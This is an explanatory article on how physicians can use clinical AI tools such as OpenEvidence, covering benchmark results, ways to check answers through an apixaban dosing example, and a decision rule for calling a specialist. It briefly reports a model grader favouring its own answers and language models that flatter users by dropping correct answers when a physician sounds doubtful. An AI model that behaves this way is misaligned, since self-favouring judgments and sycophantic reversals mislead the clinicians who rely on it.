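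HealthBench's scoring rules may partly explain why its scores differ from physicians' preferences. Answers earn points for sending a patient to emergency care, asking for missing context and adapting the language to the reader. A literature summary written for doctors can lose points on all of these and still be what a cardiologist wants to read. Physicians comparing two answers can ignore a missing feature that doesn't matter for the question.

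Bias in the AI graders may also have contributed to OpenEvidence's last place in New York, but is unlikely to explain it alone. Feng and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 judge the same pairs of answers as the physicians. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, and its rankings of the four systems tended to be the opposite of the physicians'. Still, the AI judges generally agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) also examines AI judges' bias towards their own answers, using all 620 Real-POCQi questions and eight models.

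The teams also accessed OpenEvidence differently. The NYU researchers typed questions into the website, while Feng and colleagues used a programming interface to avoid errors from copying answers off the page. In *NOHARM*, a third test described below, several clinical products scored lower when researchers typed the questions than when they used the programming interface, although the testing dates also differed. If the access method caused the gap, studies that use the programming interface overstate the quality of the answers physicians get from the website.

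The NYU benchmarks and Real-POCQi tested OpenEvidence nine months apart. The company doesn't publish version numbers, so outsiders can't tell how much the tool improved in that time. A single team could settle most of the dispute by running both sets of real queries through the same versions of the tools and having the same physicians grade the answers with both methods.

Real-POCQi also has limitations. OpenEvidence helped plan the data collection, emailed the survey to 12,000 physicians and paid those who took part. Only 149 physicians (1.2%) finished it. None of the authors works for the company, and Feng analysed the data without knowing which system was which, but one co-author, Anupam Jena, also wrote the *JAMA* usage study with OpenEvidence employees. About half the graders had OpenEvidence accounts and may have recognized its style. Graders without accounts also preferred OpenEvidence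 for accuracy, by 22.6 points, compared with 33.8 points among account holders.

Longer answers also did better. GPT-5.5's answer was shorter in 83.4% of its comparisons, but when its answer was longer, its deficit in accuracy disappeared. Some graders evidently counted fuller answers as more accurate. OpenEvidence kept a 17.2-point lead even when its answers were shorter, so length doesn't account for its whole advantage.

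Graders also often disagreed. Feng and colleagues counted two graders as agreeing if their ratings were within one step of each other on the five-step scale. By this standard, graders agreed about 75% of the time, compared with the 52% expected if both had chosen ratings at random. If specialists disagree this much about which answer is more accurate, a generalist outside her field will probably find it even harder to judge.

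### How the tools compare with human help

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) is the test closest to a generalist's choice between an AI tool and a specialist. It uses 100 e-consults from Stanford Health Care, which are questions that primary care physicians sent to specialists. There are ten from each of ten specialties, with details changed to protect the patients. Foundations and public research agencies funded the study, which was revised in July 2026, and several authors have consulted for Google.

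The method works as follows:

1. The researchers listed what a physician might plausibly do in each case, such as ordering a test, starting a drug or sending the patient to hospital. They ended up with 4,249 actions.
2. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated each action from 1 to 9. Actions rated 7 or more belong in the plan, and those rated 3 or less do not.
3. A 9 means that omitting the action could cause severe harm, and a 1 means that carrying it out could. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it so.
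4. An AI grader matches each system's written plan to the list and records what it wrongly recommends and what it leaves out.

Wu and colleagues evaluated 20 language models and four clinical tools. The best system's plans could have caused severe harm in 2.9% of cases, and the worst system's in 24.6%. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. Because doing nothing can harm only by omission, 37% is the share of cases in which there was something critical to omit. The best system missed something critical in at most about one in 13 of those cases, and the worst in at most about two in three, assuming that every severe error was an omission.

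More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. A physician may trust an incomplete answer because nothing on the screen looks wrong. She may recognize a dangerous dose, but she can overlook a missing blood test if she didn't know the patient needed one.

The four clinical tools had the lowest rates of severe error. AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) names them as OpenEvidence, Doximity Ask, Glass Health and AMBOSS's own LiSA. Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference among the four. With 100 original cases, an observed rate of 3% is compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 8%, so the ranking among them means little. Three of the companies still advertise their results. AMBOSS claims first place, with a severe error rate of 2.9%. Mullie (2026) promotes Doximity's result in *Doximity Outranks OpenEvidence, Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study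 of Clinical AI*. OpenEvidence (2026) instead stresses that physicians in the study who could use any resource chose its tool more than all other outside chatbots combined.

AMBOSS also quotes a score of 86.15% on the study's main measure, which is easy to mistake for the share of cases LiSA got right. It is an F1 score, which combines precision (how much of what the system recommends is appropriate) with recall (how much of what is appropriate the system recommends):

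F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Severe items count 24 times as much as mild ones, and moderate items count 8 times as much as mild ones. A system with 95% precision and 80% recall would score about 87%.

Wu and colleagues also asked 101 US generalists to write plans for these cases, with and without AI help. Even with help, the physicians scored below many of the AI systems working alone. The grading probably favoured the AI systems somewhat. The AI grader often counted an action as missing when a plan only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, and a busy physician may well tell a patient when to come back without writing it in an answer for researchers. Wu and colleagues say that the harm figures are not rates of harm to real patients.

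Specialists rated the possible actions, but nobody scored the replies that specialists had originally sent, so the study also lacks the comparison a generalist would most like to see. In 61% of cases, the reviewing specialists made small changes to the recommendations in those replies or added missing details about the patient.

OpenAI has made a more direct comparison with specialists. Soskin Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) built HealthBench Professional, a set of tasks taken from clinicians' conversations with AI. ChatGPT for Clinicians, running GPT-5.4, outscored physicians in the matching specialty, who wrote their answers with unlimited time and web access. OpenAI made both the product and the test, and in about a third of the tasks physicians were deliberately trying to make the model fail, which is not how a generalist consults a colleague. The result is still evidence against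 assuming that a specialist's written answer is better, but it doesn't extend to a specialist who can phone back with a question or examine the patient.

Informal advice from a colleague can be wrong because the colleague never heard the important facts. In *Prospective comparison of curbside versus formal consultations* (2013), Burden, Sarcone and colleagues followed 47 curbside (informal) consultations with hospitalists at an American teaching hospital. A second hospitalist then saw each patient formally. The information given in the curbside consultation was inaccurate or incomplete in 24 of the 47 cases, and in 28 the advice changed after the formal consultation.

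| Information given to the colleague | Patients | Advice changed after the formal consultation |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate or incomplete | 24 | 22 (92%) |
| Accurate and complete | 23 | 6 (26%) |

Changed advice isn't always better, and two hospitalists might disagree even with the same facts, as they did in 6 of the 23 cases with good information. The advisers were also hospitalists, not specialists in another field. Even so, a curbside consultation is a poor choice of gold standard for judging an AI tool.

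There is little evidence on whether AI support is better than consulting a person remotely. Ba Srada, Bawazir and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, found only six relevant studies up to August 2026, and one reviewer selected and assessed them all. None showed that AI reduced unnecessary referrals. In an experiment on sore throats where the AI's advice was always correct, clinicians given an AI prediction asked for more confirmatory tests in patients without a streptococcal infection than clinicians using a familiar clinical score.

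One of the six studies comes close to comparing an AI tool with an e-consult. Volunteer physicians and an AI model each answered 50 written questions from clinicians in Africa. The AI listed possible diagnoses in 82% of its replies, compared with 24% for the volunteers, and mentioned warning signs in 52%, compared with 8%. The researchers did not establish which replies were clinically accurate, so the AI may have written fuller replies without giving better advice.

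Two trials of OpenEvidence are listed on the US register ClinicalTrials.gov (NCT07037940 and NCT07199231). Ba Srada and colleagues searched that register up to 1 August 2026, but neither trial is among the six studies they included. The evidence on OpenEvidence's accuracy still comes from benchmarks and physicians' ratings, which don't measure patient outcomes.

### Looking up a fact

Real-POCQi mostly measures how well AI tools answer factual questions. Feng and colleagues published a random sample of 20 questions, and most could be answered from a textbook or a guideline. One physician asked what size distinguishes a lung nodule from a mass. Others asked how soon after delivery to recheck blood sugar in a woman with prediabetes, and whether oral fluconazole is safe in pregnancy. Graders' preference for OpenEvidence is therefore good evidence that it answers factual questions at least as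 well as the general models of mid-2026.

OpenEvidence has probably improved a lot at answering clinical questions. In *Answering real-world clinical questions using large language model based systems* (2024), nine physicians reviewed answers to 50 clinical questions and judged only 24% of OpenEvidence's answers relevant and based on evidence, compared with 2% to 10% for the general models. The researchers were also testing ChatRWD, a system they had adapted themselves. About a year later, OpenEvidence answered 89.6% of the NYU team's MedQA questions correctly. The two figures measure different things, because a literature search may not turn up the right answer, which is always among the options on a multiple-choice exam.

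OpenEvidence's more recent perfect score is less informative for a generalist than it seems, because Darwin, the model that achieved it, is a research preview open only to institutional partners and researchers, according to TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models*. The company's other September models are newer than any version of OpenEvidence in the tests described here. Newer general models have also come out, and in July Doximity was already comparing itself with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.

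No published test gives an error rate for the current OpenEvidence on simple lookups. The rate is probably lower than for the other kinds of question, because the answer is often a single statement in a source the tool can find. Even a 2% error rate would matter for drug doses, which physicians look up often.

### Diagnosis

AI's most striking results are in diagnosis. Microsoft's MAI-DxO, published in *Science* in October 2026, uses a language model to simulate a panel of physicians discussing a case. Nori and colleagues tested it on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, turned into step-by-step exercises. The system starts with a short description of the patient and receives further findings only by asking questions and ordering tests.

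In the team's 2025 preprint, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, MAI-DxO reached the correct diagnosis in 80% of cases when it ran on OpenAI's o3, and in 85.5% when set for maximum accuracy. Generalist physicians averaged 20%, but they had to work without colleagues, search engines or reference books, so their score is far below what they would achieve in practice. The journal selects instructive cases in which every patient has a condition to diagnose, so the test doesn't measure how often the system would suggest a rare disease to someone with an ordinary cough. MAI-DxO also chooses its own questions and tests, whereas an AI reference tool often has to work from a single typed question.

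One cohort that Ba Srada and colleagues reviewed included ordinary patients, across 102,059 online primary care visits. The clinician's final diagnosis was somewhere on the AI's list in 84.2% of visits and at the top in 60.9%. The clinicians had seen the list before deciding, so some of this agreement may come from clinicians following the AI. The AI's true accuracy could be lower than these figures, or higher if clinicians sometimes rejected a correct suggestion.

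A diagnosis also depends on which diseases are common where the patient lives. In *Promise or Precaution*, Benjamin, Masters and colleagues (2026) tested OpenEvidence on ten common conditions in June and July 2025. Eleven of the authors, working in the United States, Canada, Uruguay, Kenya, Taiwan and Oman, rated the answers themselves and judged 88% completely or almost entirely accurate. This is the closest available figure to an overall accuracy rate for OpenEvidence on open questions. But for a feverish child in Kenya, the tool failed to list malaria as a possible cause, an omission that might have been acceptable in Boston but could have been fatal in Nairobi.

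Besides naming the disease, the physician has to decide how quickly to act. Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) tested OpenEvidence on triage cases in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* and found that it leaned towards caution in this decision.

### Choosing a treatment

Physicians ask OpenEvidence about treatment and management more than anything else, but direct tests of its answers to these questions have been small. In 2025, Hurt and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic tried the tool on five primary care cases involving common chronic conditions. The physicians who reviewed the answers found them clear and relevant, but the answers mostly supported plans the physicians already had. Five cases are too few to estimate an error rate, and all five were within the generalist's own field, where generalists need the tool least.

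Benjamin and colleagues found that treatment advice was less suitable outside the United States. Their prompts gave the clinician's institution and country, yet the references were overwhelmingly American and included none from poorer regions such as Africa. Raters in other countries gave the management plans lower marks for following guidelines. University of Toronto reviewers noted that Canadians must tell OpenEvidence where they are, but doing so may not be enough to get Canadian advice. The study tested the tool as it was in mid-2025, and the comparison rests on only 21 American ratings and 59 from elsewhere.

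For everyday complaints, AI recommendations can match or exceed physicians' in quality. Ba Srada and colleagues describe a study of 461 online urgent care visits in which reviewers rated the AI's recommendations optimal in 77.1% of cases and the physicians' in 67.1%. The AI followed guidelines more closely and was more likely to detect warning signs, while physicians were better at avoiding unnecessary emergency department visits. The study excluded cases in which the AI had low confidence, so its figures cover only cases that were relatively easy for the AI. Reviewers also knew which recommendations came from the AI.

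A recommendation can be correct for most patients with a condition but unnecessary for a particular patient. Joel Selanikio, a paediatrician at Georgetown University Hospital, told Spichak that he gets better answers from OpenEvidence than from general models. He also said it would be "crazy" and "a huge waste of resources" to follow every recommendation for every patient. *NOHARM* would miss much of this waste because its raters considered medical harm but not cost.

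### Managing an unusual patient

The choice of tool seems to matter more here. One *NOHARM* case involves a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma who had a severe reaction to an infusion of the immunotherapy drug nivolumab. She wants to continue treatment, and her next dose is due in two weeks. GPT-5.5 recommended cancelling that dose, speaking to her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergist. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended going ahead with a slower infusion and drugs to prevent another reaction, partly because she wanted to continue. Its plan included close monitoring and a warning about the risk, so a generalist who had never managed such a reaction might have found it reasonable.

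Rodman told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence, a clinical tool, for simple lookups such as a drug dose, but takes a tricky case to a general model for a second opinion. But in *NOHARM*, of which he is a senior author, the clinical tools as a group outperformed the best general models on perplexing questions that primary care physicians had sent to specialists, whether or not the researchers asked for a complete plan. A general chatbot may still suit him better, since he can argue with it at length, and *NOHARM* scored only the reply to a single question.

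Irrelevant details in a patient's history can make the advice worse, and unusual patients often have long histories. For each case, specialists chose ten changes that should not affect the right plan, such as an additional past illness. Every system did worse on the altered versions, though the clinical tools declined less than the general models. A generalist using any of them can't assume that extra history is harmless.

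Leaving out a relevant detail may be even worse. Wu and colleagues added information to some cases to make the questions answerable, and they acknowledge that this may have raised both AI and physician scores. In practice, a physician asking about an unfamiliar disease has to supply those details herself.

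## How to ask the tool and check its answer

Suppose a family physician wants to prescribe apixaban, a blood thinner that prevents strokes, for an 82-year-old man with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. He weighs 58 kg, and his creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, is 1.1 mg/dL. The US label sets the usual dose for this condition at 5 mg twice a day. It halves the dose to 2.5 mg twice a day for patients who meet at least two of these criteria:

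- age 80 or older
- weight 60 kg or less
- creatinine 1.5 mg/dL or higher

This man meets the criteria for age and weight, so the right dose is 2.5 mg. If the physician forgets to mention his weight, an AI reference tool can give her the wrong dose even if it cites the correct document.

She can guard against this and other mistakes by working in this order:

1. Write down her own view.
2. State the patient facts that could change the answer.
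3. Ask for a recommendation and the reasoning behind it.
4. Open the source cited for the decisive claim.
5. Look for what the answer leaves out.
6. Ask what would make the answer wrong.

Researchers have tested parts of this procedure, but apparently never the whole.

### Writing down a view first

The physician might write down "apixaban 5 mg twice daily, kidneys normal" before she opens the tool. If the tool then recommends 2.5 mg, she has a specific disagreement to settle. Without the note, she might find 2.5 mg plausible and never realize she had misremembered the rule.

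*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether physicians should work through a case before or after seeing an AI's analysis. In the winter of 2024–25, 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, worked through up to six written cases in an hour. The AI was a version of GPT-4 with custom instructions. In one group, 27 physicians saw its analysis before giving their own. The other 43 first answered using ordinary resources such as UpToDate or Google. They then pasted the case and their answers into the AI, read its analysis and could revise their answers. Both groups could also see a table comparing their analysis with the AI's, including criticisms of each diagnosis.

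| | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary resources | 75% |
| Physicians who answered first, then saw the AI's analysis | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The trial had no separate group working without AI. The 75% is the average for the first answers of physicians who then consulted the AI, so their gain of about seven points includes any improvement from looking at the case again.

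The three-point gap between the two AI groups could easily be due to chance. But the physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and the next steps, the parts of the score closest to real decisions. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites similar findings from earlier research, in which a computer's suggestions improved diagnosis when physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis but made little difference afterwards.

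This is a weaker argument against writing down a view first than it seems. The AI outscored the physicians, so following it was usually the better choice on these cases. The main reason to form a view first is that it may help a physician resist a wrong answer, and the trial didn't measure whether it does.

The physicians who answered first also gave their answers to the AI, which seems to have sometimes influenced its output even though it was instructed to disregard the physician's input. Everett and colleagues compared 29 cases from each group. The AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the physician had answered first, and in 3% when the AI had gone first. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. The physicians who answered first therefore got a less independent second opinion, which may explain some of their lower score.

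The results suggest that physicians could write down their view but leave it out of the question, though the trial didn't test this. "What dose should this patient take?" is better than "Is 5 mg right for this patient?", because the second question shows the tool which answer the physician expects.

Writing down an answer before consulting the AI takes little time. Physicians who did so spent 57 seconds longer on each case, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference was 92 seconds once the researchers excluded six people who had not followed the instructions. Writing first also leaves a record of what the tool changed, without which nobody could tell when it had made an answer worse. After these physicians consulted the AI, their scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

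### Choosing the patient facts

The physicians in the trial pasted in complete cases, with the history, examination and test results already selected, so the trial didn't test whether they would have picked the right facts themselves. Other studies suggest that this choice matters. When hospitalists gave informal advice based on inaccurate or incomplete information, a formal consultation usually changed the advice. A physician can't solve the problem by typing in everything she knows, because irrelevant details made the AI systems' plans worse in the Stanford e-consult test.

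For apixaban, a single missing number changes the dose:

| Facts in the question | Criteria met | Dose under the US label |
|---|---|---|
| Age 82, creatinine 1.1 mg/dL | Age | 5 mg twice a day |
| Age 82, creatinine 1.1 mg/dL, weight 58 kg | Age and weight | 2.5 mg twice a day |

A good answer to the incomplete question would list all three criteria or ask for the weight, and a physician who read to the end would notice that the weight was missing. A short answer of "5 mg twice daily" with a link to the label would look just as trustworthy, and the label does give that dose for most patients.

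A generalist who doesn't know which facts matter can ask the tool in two stages. She first asks, "Which patient characteristics change the dose of apixaban in atrial fibrillation?" She then looks up each one in her patient's chart and asks about that patient. This is sensible, but no experiment supports it, and it fails if the first answer is incomplete. Unlike a single question, it lets her check the list of criteria against the drug's label before adding any patient details.

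A tool connected to the hospital's records may retrieve the patient's weight, but the last recorded weight could be two years old, and elderly patients often lose weight. The physician should give the unit, and the date of any measurement that might have changed since it was taken. This man weighs 58 kg, or 128 pounds. If she entered "128" without a unit and the tool read it as kilograms, he would appear to be far above the limit.

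None of this requires his name. Jeannot advises Swiss physicians never to type anything into OpenEvidence that could identify a patient.

The tool can also get a fact wrong after the physician has entered it correctly. In one of Everett and colleagues' cases, the AI stated that a patient had a fever when the recorded temperature was 99.6°F, below the usual threshold of 100.4°F. One physician objected, and the AI corrected itself. Comparing the facts repeated in an answer with the chart takes a few seconds.

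### Asking for the reasoning

For this patient, a useful question would be: "What dose of apixaban does the US label give for atrial fibrillation in an 82-year-old man who weighs 58 kg and has a creatinine of 1.1 mg/dL? Go through each criterion." The answer should show that he meets the age and weight criteria but not the creatinine criterion. She can check each point against the chart and the label. If she had forgotten to include his weight, an answer that went through each criterion would probably have shown that it was missing.

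Spitzer and colleagues tested how the form of an AI's explanation affects physicians. They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three forms. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

| What GPT-4 provided | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Wrong AI diagnoses that radiologists adopted |
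|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses in order of likelihood, with short justifications | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges in the last column cover cases where GPT-4's explanation was right and cases where it was wrong. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was clearly more than chance would explain (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2 points).

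Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists spot the AI's errors. Their data support this only when the reasoning is compared with the list. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning adopted wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a diagnosis with hardly any explanation. They scored higher partly because GPT-4 was right more often when it had to reason in steps. Their advantage remained when the researchers adjusted for whether the AI was right, but it was no longer significant when the researchers looked only at cases that GPT-4 got either right or wrong in every format. That analysis left out many of the cases where the advice could make a difference.

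The figures for wrong advice also come from only four cases, because GPT-4 was 80% accurate on the 20 tested. The 30% is based on how 23 radiologists handled those four mistakes.

The result for lists of possible diagnoses is a useful warning because a list looks like the more cautious answer. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options can seem complete and discourage the reader from thinking of a sixth. A generalist who wants a list can still ask for one, but should then ask for the findings for and against the leading diagnosis.

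These radiologists had an average of 13.6 years' experience and were judging scans, their own specialty. People who know less about a subject may respond differently to an explanation. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* describes a 2026 experiment on skin disease in which explanations improved nonexperts' accuracy, largely because the nonexperts deferred to the AI. Explanations written by a language model were especially persuasive. A generalist with a question about another specialty is somewhere between these nonexperts and the radiologists. She can check whether 58 is less than 60 as well as a cardiologist can, but she may not be able to judge an argument about an unusual antibody result.

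Reasoning can also reveal a right answer that rests on a wrong rule. Suppose the tool recommends 2.5 mg "because of reduced kidney function". The usual formula for estimating a man's creatinine clearance (how fast the kidneys clear creatinine from the blood) gives:

(140 − age) × weight / (72 × creatinine) = (58 × 58) / (72 × 1.1) ≈ 42 mL/min

That clearance is low, so the explanation sounds reasonable, but the label's rule for atrial fibrillation uses the creatinine level, not clearance, and 1.1 mg/dL is below the threshold. A man of the same age and creatinine who weighed 65 kg would have a clearance of about 48 mL/min. The same faulty reasoning would halve his dose too, although he meets only one criterion and should take 5 mg.

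Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge that the reasoning a tool displays may not be how the model reached its answer. The physician should therefore check the claims in that reasoning.

### Opening the cited source

In an editorial accompanying the *JAMA* study of OpenEvidence's users, Khera, Bibbins-Domingo and Ross warned that a citation does not validate an answer, according to Jeannot's summary. The tool can misinterpret a genuine reference, or interpret it correctly but apply it to a patient it doesn't fit.

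OpenEvidence seems to rarely invent references. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Quality of OpenEvidence across Five Medical Specialties*, examined all 4,979 citations in its answers to 150 questions. They confirmed none as fabricated and found attribution errors in three abstracts. They did not test whether the references supported the answers' clinical claims. Errors of that kind are more worrying, and a systematic review of 11 early studies, *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, lists misinterpretation despite accurate citations among the tool's limitations, along with uneven accuracy in complex cases.

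A tool may display the names of famous journals, but no journal has peer-reviewed the answer it generates. An opinion piece published on Doximity, whose owner sells a rival tool, makes this point and adds that a partnership with a journal is a business arrangement. Doximity has an interest in criticizing a competitor, but the argument is correct and applies equally to Doximity's own product.

Lotan and colleagues' totals average about 33 citations per question, more than a physician can open between appointments. She should open the citation for the claim that, if false, would change her plan. For apixaban, that claim is the dose. For a patient with a lung nodule, it might be the size at which a guideline recommends a biopsy.

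Once the source is open, she can check these points:

- It contains the claim, with the same numbers.
- It concerns the same condition and a similar patient.
- It is still current.
- She is reading the full text if the answer depends on a detail that an abstract would omit.

The condition matters with apixaban because the label also covers the treatment of blood clots in the legs and lungs, where the three-criteria rule doesn't apply. A tool could quote the label accurately but give the dosing for a different disease.

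Physicians have reason to open an answer's sources because they usually can't tell from the answer alone that the tool misread a source, but often can once they read it. No experiment described here shows how many mistakes physicians catch this way. Jeannot recommends checking every answer that guides treatment, and checking more carefully the further the question is from the physician's own practice.

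### What EvidenceGrade checks

According to Pennic, AI summaries can give a small observational study the same weight as a large randomized trial. OpenEvidence (2026) responded to this common fault with EvidenceGrade, a feature that grades the cited literature. Samuel Finlayson, an OpenEvidence executive who helped lead the feature's development, said clinicians need to know "how much weight the underlying evidence can bear".

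The feature uses the GRADE scale, which has four levels of certainty and is also used by the World Health Organization and Cochrane. BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* explains that a high rating means the raters are very confident that a treatment's true effect is close to the estimate, while a very low rating means the true effect is probably markedly different.

Panels of experts have formally graded the evidence on only a small fraction of the questions physicians ask, and EvidenceGrade covers many of the others in seconds. A generalist who sees a low grade for the evidence behind a confident recommendation has good reason to be careful.

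But a high grade for the studies doesn't make the answer right. The trials behind apixaban could earn the highest grade while the tool recommended twice the right dose for this man. GRADE allows raters to lower the certainty when the people studied differ from those in the question, but a grade can't reflect a patient's weight if nobody entered it, or an important paper if the search never found it.

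A good answer can also rest on weak evidence. Trip Database's *From GRADE to AskTrip* (2026), published by the makers of another medical question-answering tool, describes an answer about salicylic acid that got a high score even though its supporting evidence got a low one. The answer scored well because it explained the chemistry correctly and stated that no study had compared the treatments directly. For a physician, an honest answer based on weak evidence is often more useful than a misleading one based on strong evidence.

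EvidenceGrade assigns grades automatically, but BMJ Best Practice warns that GRADE "cannot be implemented mechanically" and that two people can reasonably rate the same evidence differently. *How Should OpenEvidence EvidenceGrade Be Independently Validated?*, a blog post by the competitor iatroX, proposes that trained reviewers grade the same questions independently and compare the results. Such a test would also need to measure how often the reviewers disagree with each other. If two panels give different grades a quarter of the time, EvidenceGrade could differ from either panel just as often without being any worse.

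### Finding what is missing

Omissions were the most common severe errors in the Stanford e-consult test, but there is little evidence on whether physicians can find them when they look for them. The most obvious method is to compare the tool's answer with the view the physician wrote down and ask about anything that appears only in her notes.

She can also ask separately about what a narrow question tends to leave out, such as other drugs, monitoring and reasons to stop treatment. Itraconazole, a drug for fungal infections, raises the level of apixaban in the blood. According to the label, physicians should halve the apixaban dose for patients taking both drugs, but avoid the combination in patients already on 2.5 mg. If this man were taking itraconazole, "2.5 mg twice a day" would be the correct answer to the question about his age, weight and kidneys, but he still shouldn't take the two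 drugs together.

AI tools also often miss recent research. Sensible Medicine's *Behind the Magic* uses the example of stents for stable angina, chest pain that comes on predictably with exertion. The COURAGE trial found in 2007 that adding a stent to drug treatment did not prevent deaths or heart attacks. For years afterward, a tool searching the literature would still have found more papers for stenting than against it. Retrieval systems are likely to fail when better evidence exists but older papers outnumber it. A physician can ask specifically for trials and guidelines from the past two years, or open the specialist society's current guideline herself. This too is sensible practice, but the trials described here did not test it.

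### Asking what would make the answer wrong

Asking "Are you sure?" is a poor final check, because language models tend to agree with their users and may change a correct answer when a physician sounds doubtful. Everett and colleagues link this tendency to training that rewards the answers people prefer. Repeating the question in a new conversation is somewhat better, since the AI in their trial sometimes gave different diagnoses for the same case. A different answer would show the physician that the first one was unstable, but two identical answers could still contain the same mistake.

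Asking which fact about the patient would change the recommendation is more useful, because the physician can then check that fact. No trial described here has tested this question either. For apixaban, the answer should be that the man would need 5 mg if he weighed more than 60 kg. A rise in his creatinine to 1.5 would not change the dose, since he already meets two criteria for the lower dose. A mechanical heart valve would rule out apixaban.

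The physician shouldn't judge the result by how confident she feels. Nearly all the physicians in the trial (96–97%) said the AI's recommendations made them more confident in their diagnoses, including some whose decisions had got worse.

This patient is only 2 kg below the limit, so his dose depends on a weight that could be out of date or include a winter coat. She can check it by weighing him again. If she can't establish or interpret a fact that would change the answer herself, she has a reason to consider calling a specialist.

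## How to decide whether to call a specialist

A physician who has checked the tool's answer may still act on a wrong plan. Whether she should call a specialist depends on both how likely the error is and how much harm it could do. A 10% chance of choosing the wrong eczema cream may be acceptable, but a 10% chance of choosing the wrong blood thinner for a pregnant woman is not. Physicians describe only loosely how much risk justifies a call, but decision theory offers a way to calculate it.

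### A threshold for calling

*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. A physician should neither test nor treat if the probability is below the lower threshold, and should treat without testing if it is above the higher one. She should order a diagnostic test only if the probability is between the two, and then base treatment on the result.

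A consultation resembles a test, because it costs something, usually improves the decision and occasionally makes it worse. A similar calculation therefore gives a rule for calling a specialist. It needs five quantities:

- r, the residual error
- L, the harm that a wrong plan does
- q, the chance that the specialist corrects a wrong plan
- e, the chance that the specialist spoils a right plan
- C, the cost of consulting, including any harm from delay

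L and C have to be in the same units. If the physician acts without calling, the expected harm is rL. If she calls, she pays C whatever happens. The specialist fails to correct a wrong plan with probability r(1 − q) and spoils a right one with probability (1 − r)e, so the expected total is:

C + r(1 − q)L + (1 − r)eL

Calling pays when this total is smaller than rL. Cancelling the common terms leaves C + (1 − r)eL < rqL. Dividing by L and collecting the terms in r gives the rule:

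r > (C/L + e) / (q + e)

The table applies it to three cases with invented values. In all of them q is 0.7 and e is 0.02, and one unit is the cost of an ordinary consultation.

| Case | L | C | Call if r exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor harm, such as a poorly chosen eczema cream | 5 | 1 | 31% |
| Grave harm, such as the wrong blood thinner in pregnancy | 100 | 1 | 4% |
| Grave harm with dangerous delay, such as suspected giant cell arteritis | 100 | 10 | 17% |

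Giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries, can blind a patient while the physician waits for advice, so the penalty for consulting is ten times as large in that row.

Suppose r is 10% for 100 patients like the pregnant woman. Without a specialist, 10 of them get a wrong plan, for a total harm of 1,000 units. If the physician calls about all 100, the specialist corrects 7 of the 10 wrong plans but replaces about 2 of the 90 right ones with wrong ones. Roughly 5 patients then have a wrong plan. The harm falls to about 480 units, and the calls add 100 units.

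With these values, the threshold is about 3% even for a free, instant consultation, because the specialist sometimes changes a right plan for the worse. If C is greater than qL, calling is never worthwhile. For the eczema cream, qL is 3.5 units, so if seeing a dermatologist means a day off work and a long drive, the physician would do better to try another cream.

The rule has only one threshold because it compares acting on the plan with asking about it. In an emergency, there is also a second threshold, similar to Pauker and Kassirer's upper one, above which the physician should act without asking. For example, a physician who strongly suspects a stroke shouldn't write to a neurologist for advice, because the patient needs an ambulance.

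Choosing L and C also involves personal values. *The threshold model revisited* criticizes the original model for not explicitly including the decision-maker's values and preferences. An 82-year-old who dreads hospitals may set C much higher for a referral than his physician would. In CRICO's *Bold and Wrong*, a podcast from the malpractice insurer of the Harvard medical community, the internist Tom Sequist describes research in which emergency physicians who were more averse to risk admitted more patients with chest pain to hospital. Two physicians who agree on r can therefore still disagree about whether to call a specialist.

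### What moves the threshold

A phone call can lower C a great deal. If a rheumatologist answers within ten minutes, C in the arteritis case might fall from 10 units to 1, and the threshold would fall from 17% to 4%. The physician can also start treatment and call at the same time, which avoids most of the harm from delay, provided a few hours of the wrong treatment would do little harm.

But a specialist on the phone has only the caller's summary, which can lower q and raise e. In *Prospective comparison of curbside versus formal consultations*, the hospital study by Burden and colleagues described earlier, the formal consultation led to a major change in care for 10 of the 24 patients whose physician had given inaccurate or incomplete information, and for none of the other 23. Neither the caller's seniority nor the number of questions the adviser asked predicted which summaries were faulty.

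Another set of invented values shows how this affects the choice between a phone call and a referral when L is 100:

| | Phone call | Referral |
|---|---|---|
| C | 0.5 | 10 |
| q | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| e | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Worthwhile if r exceeds | 10% | 12% |

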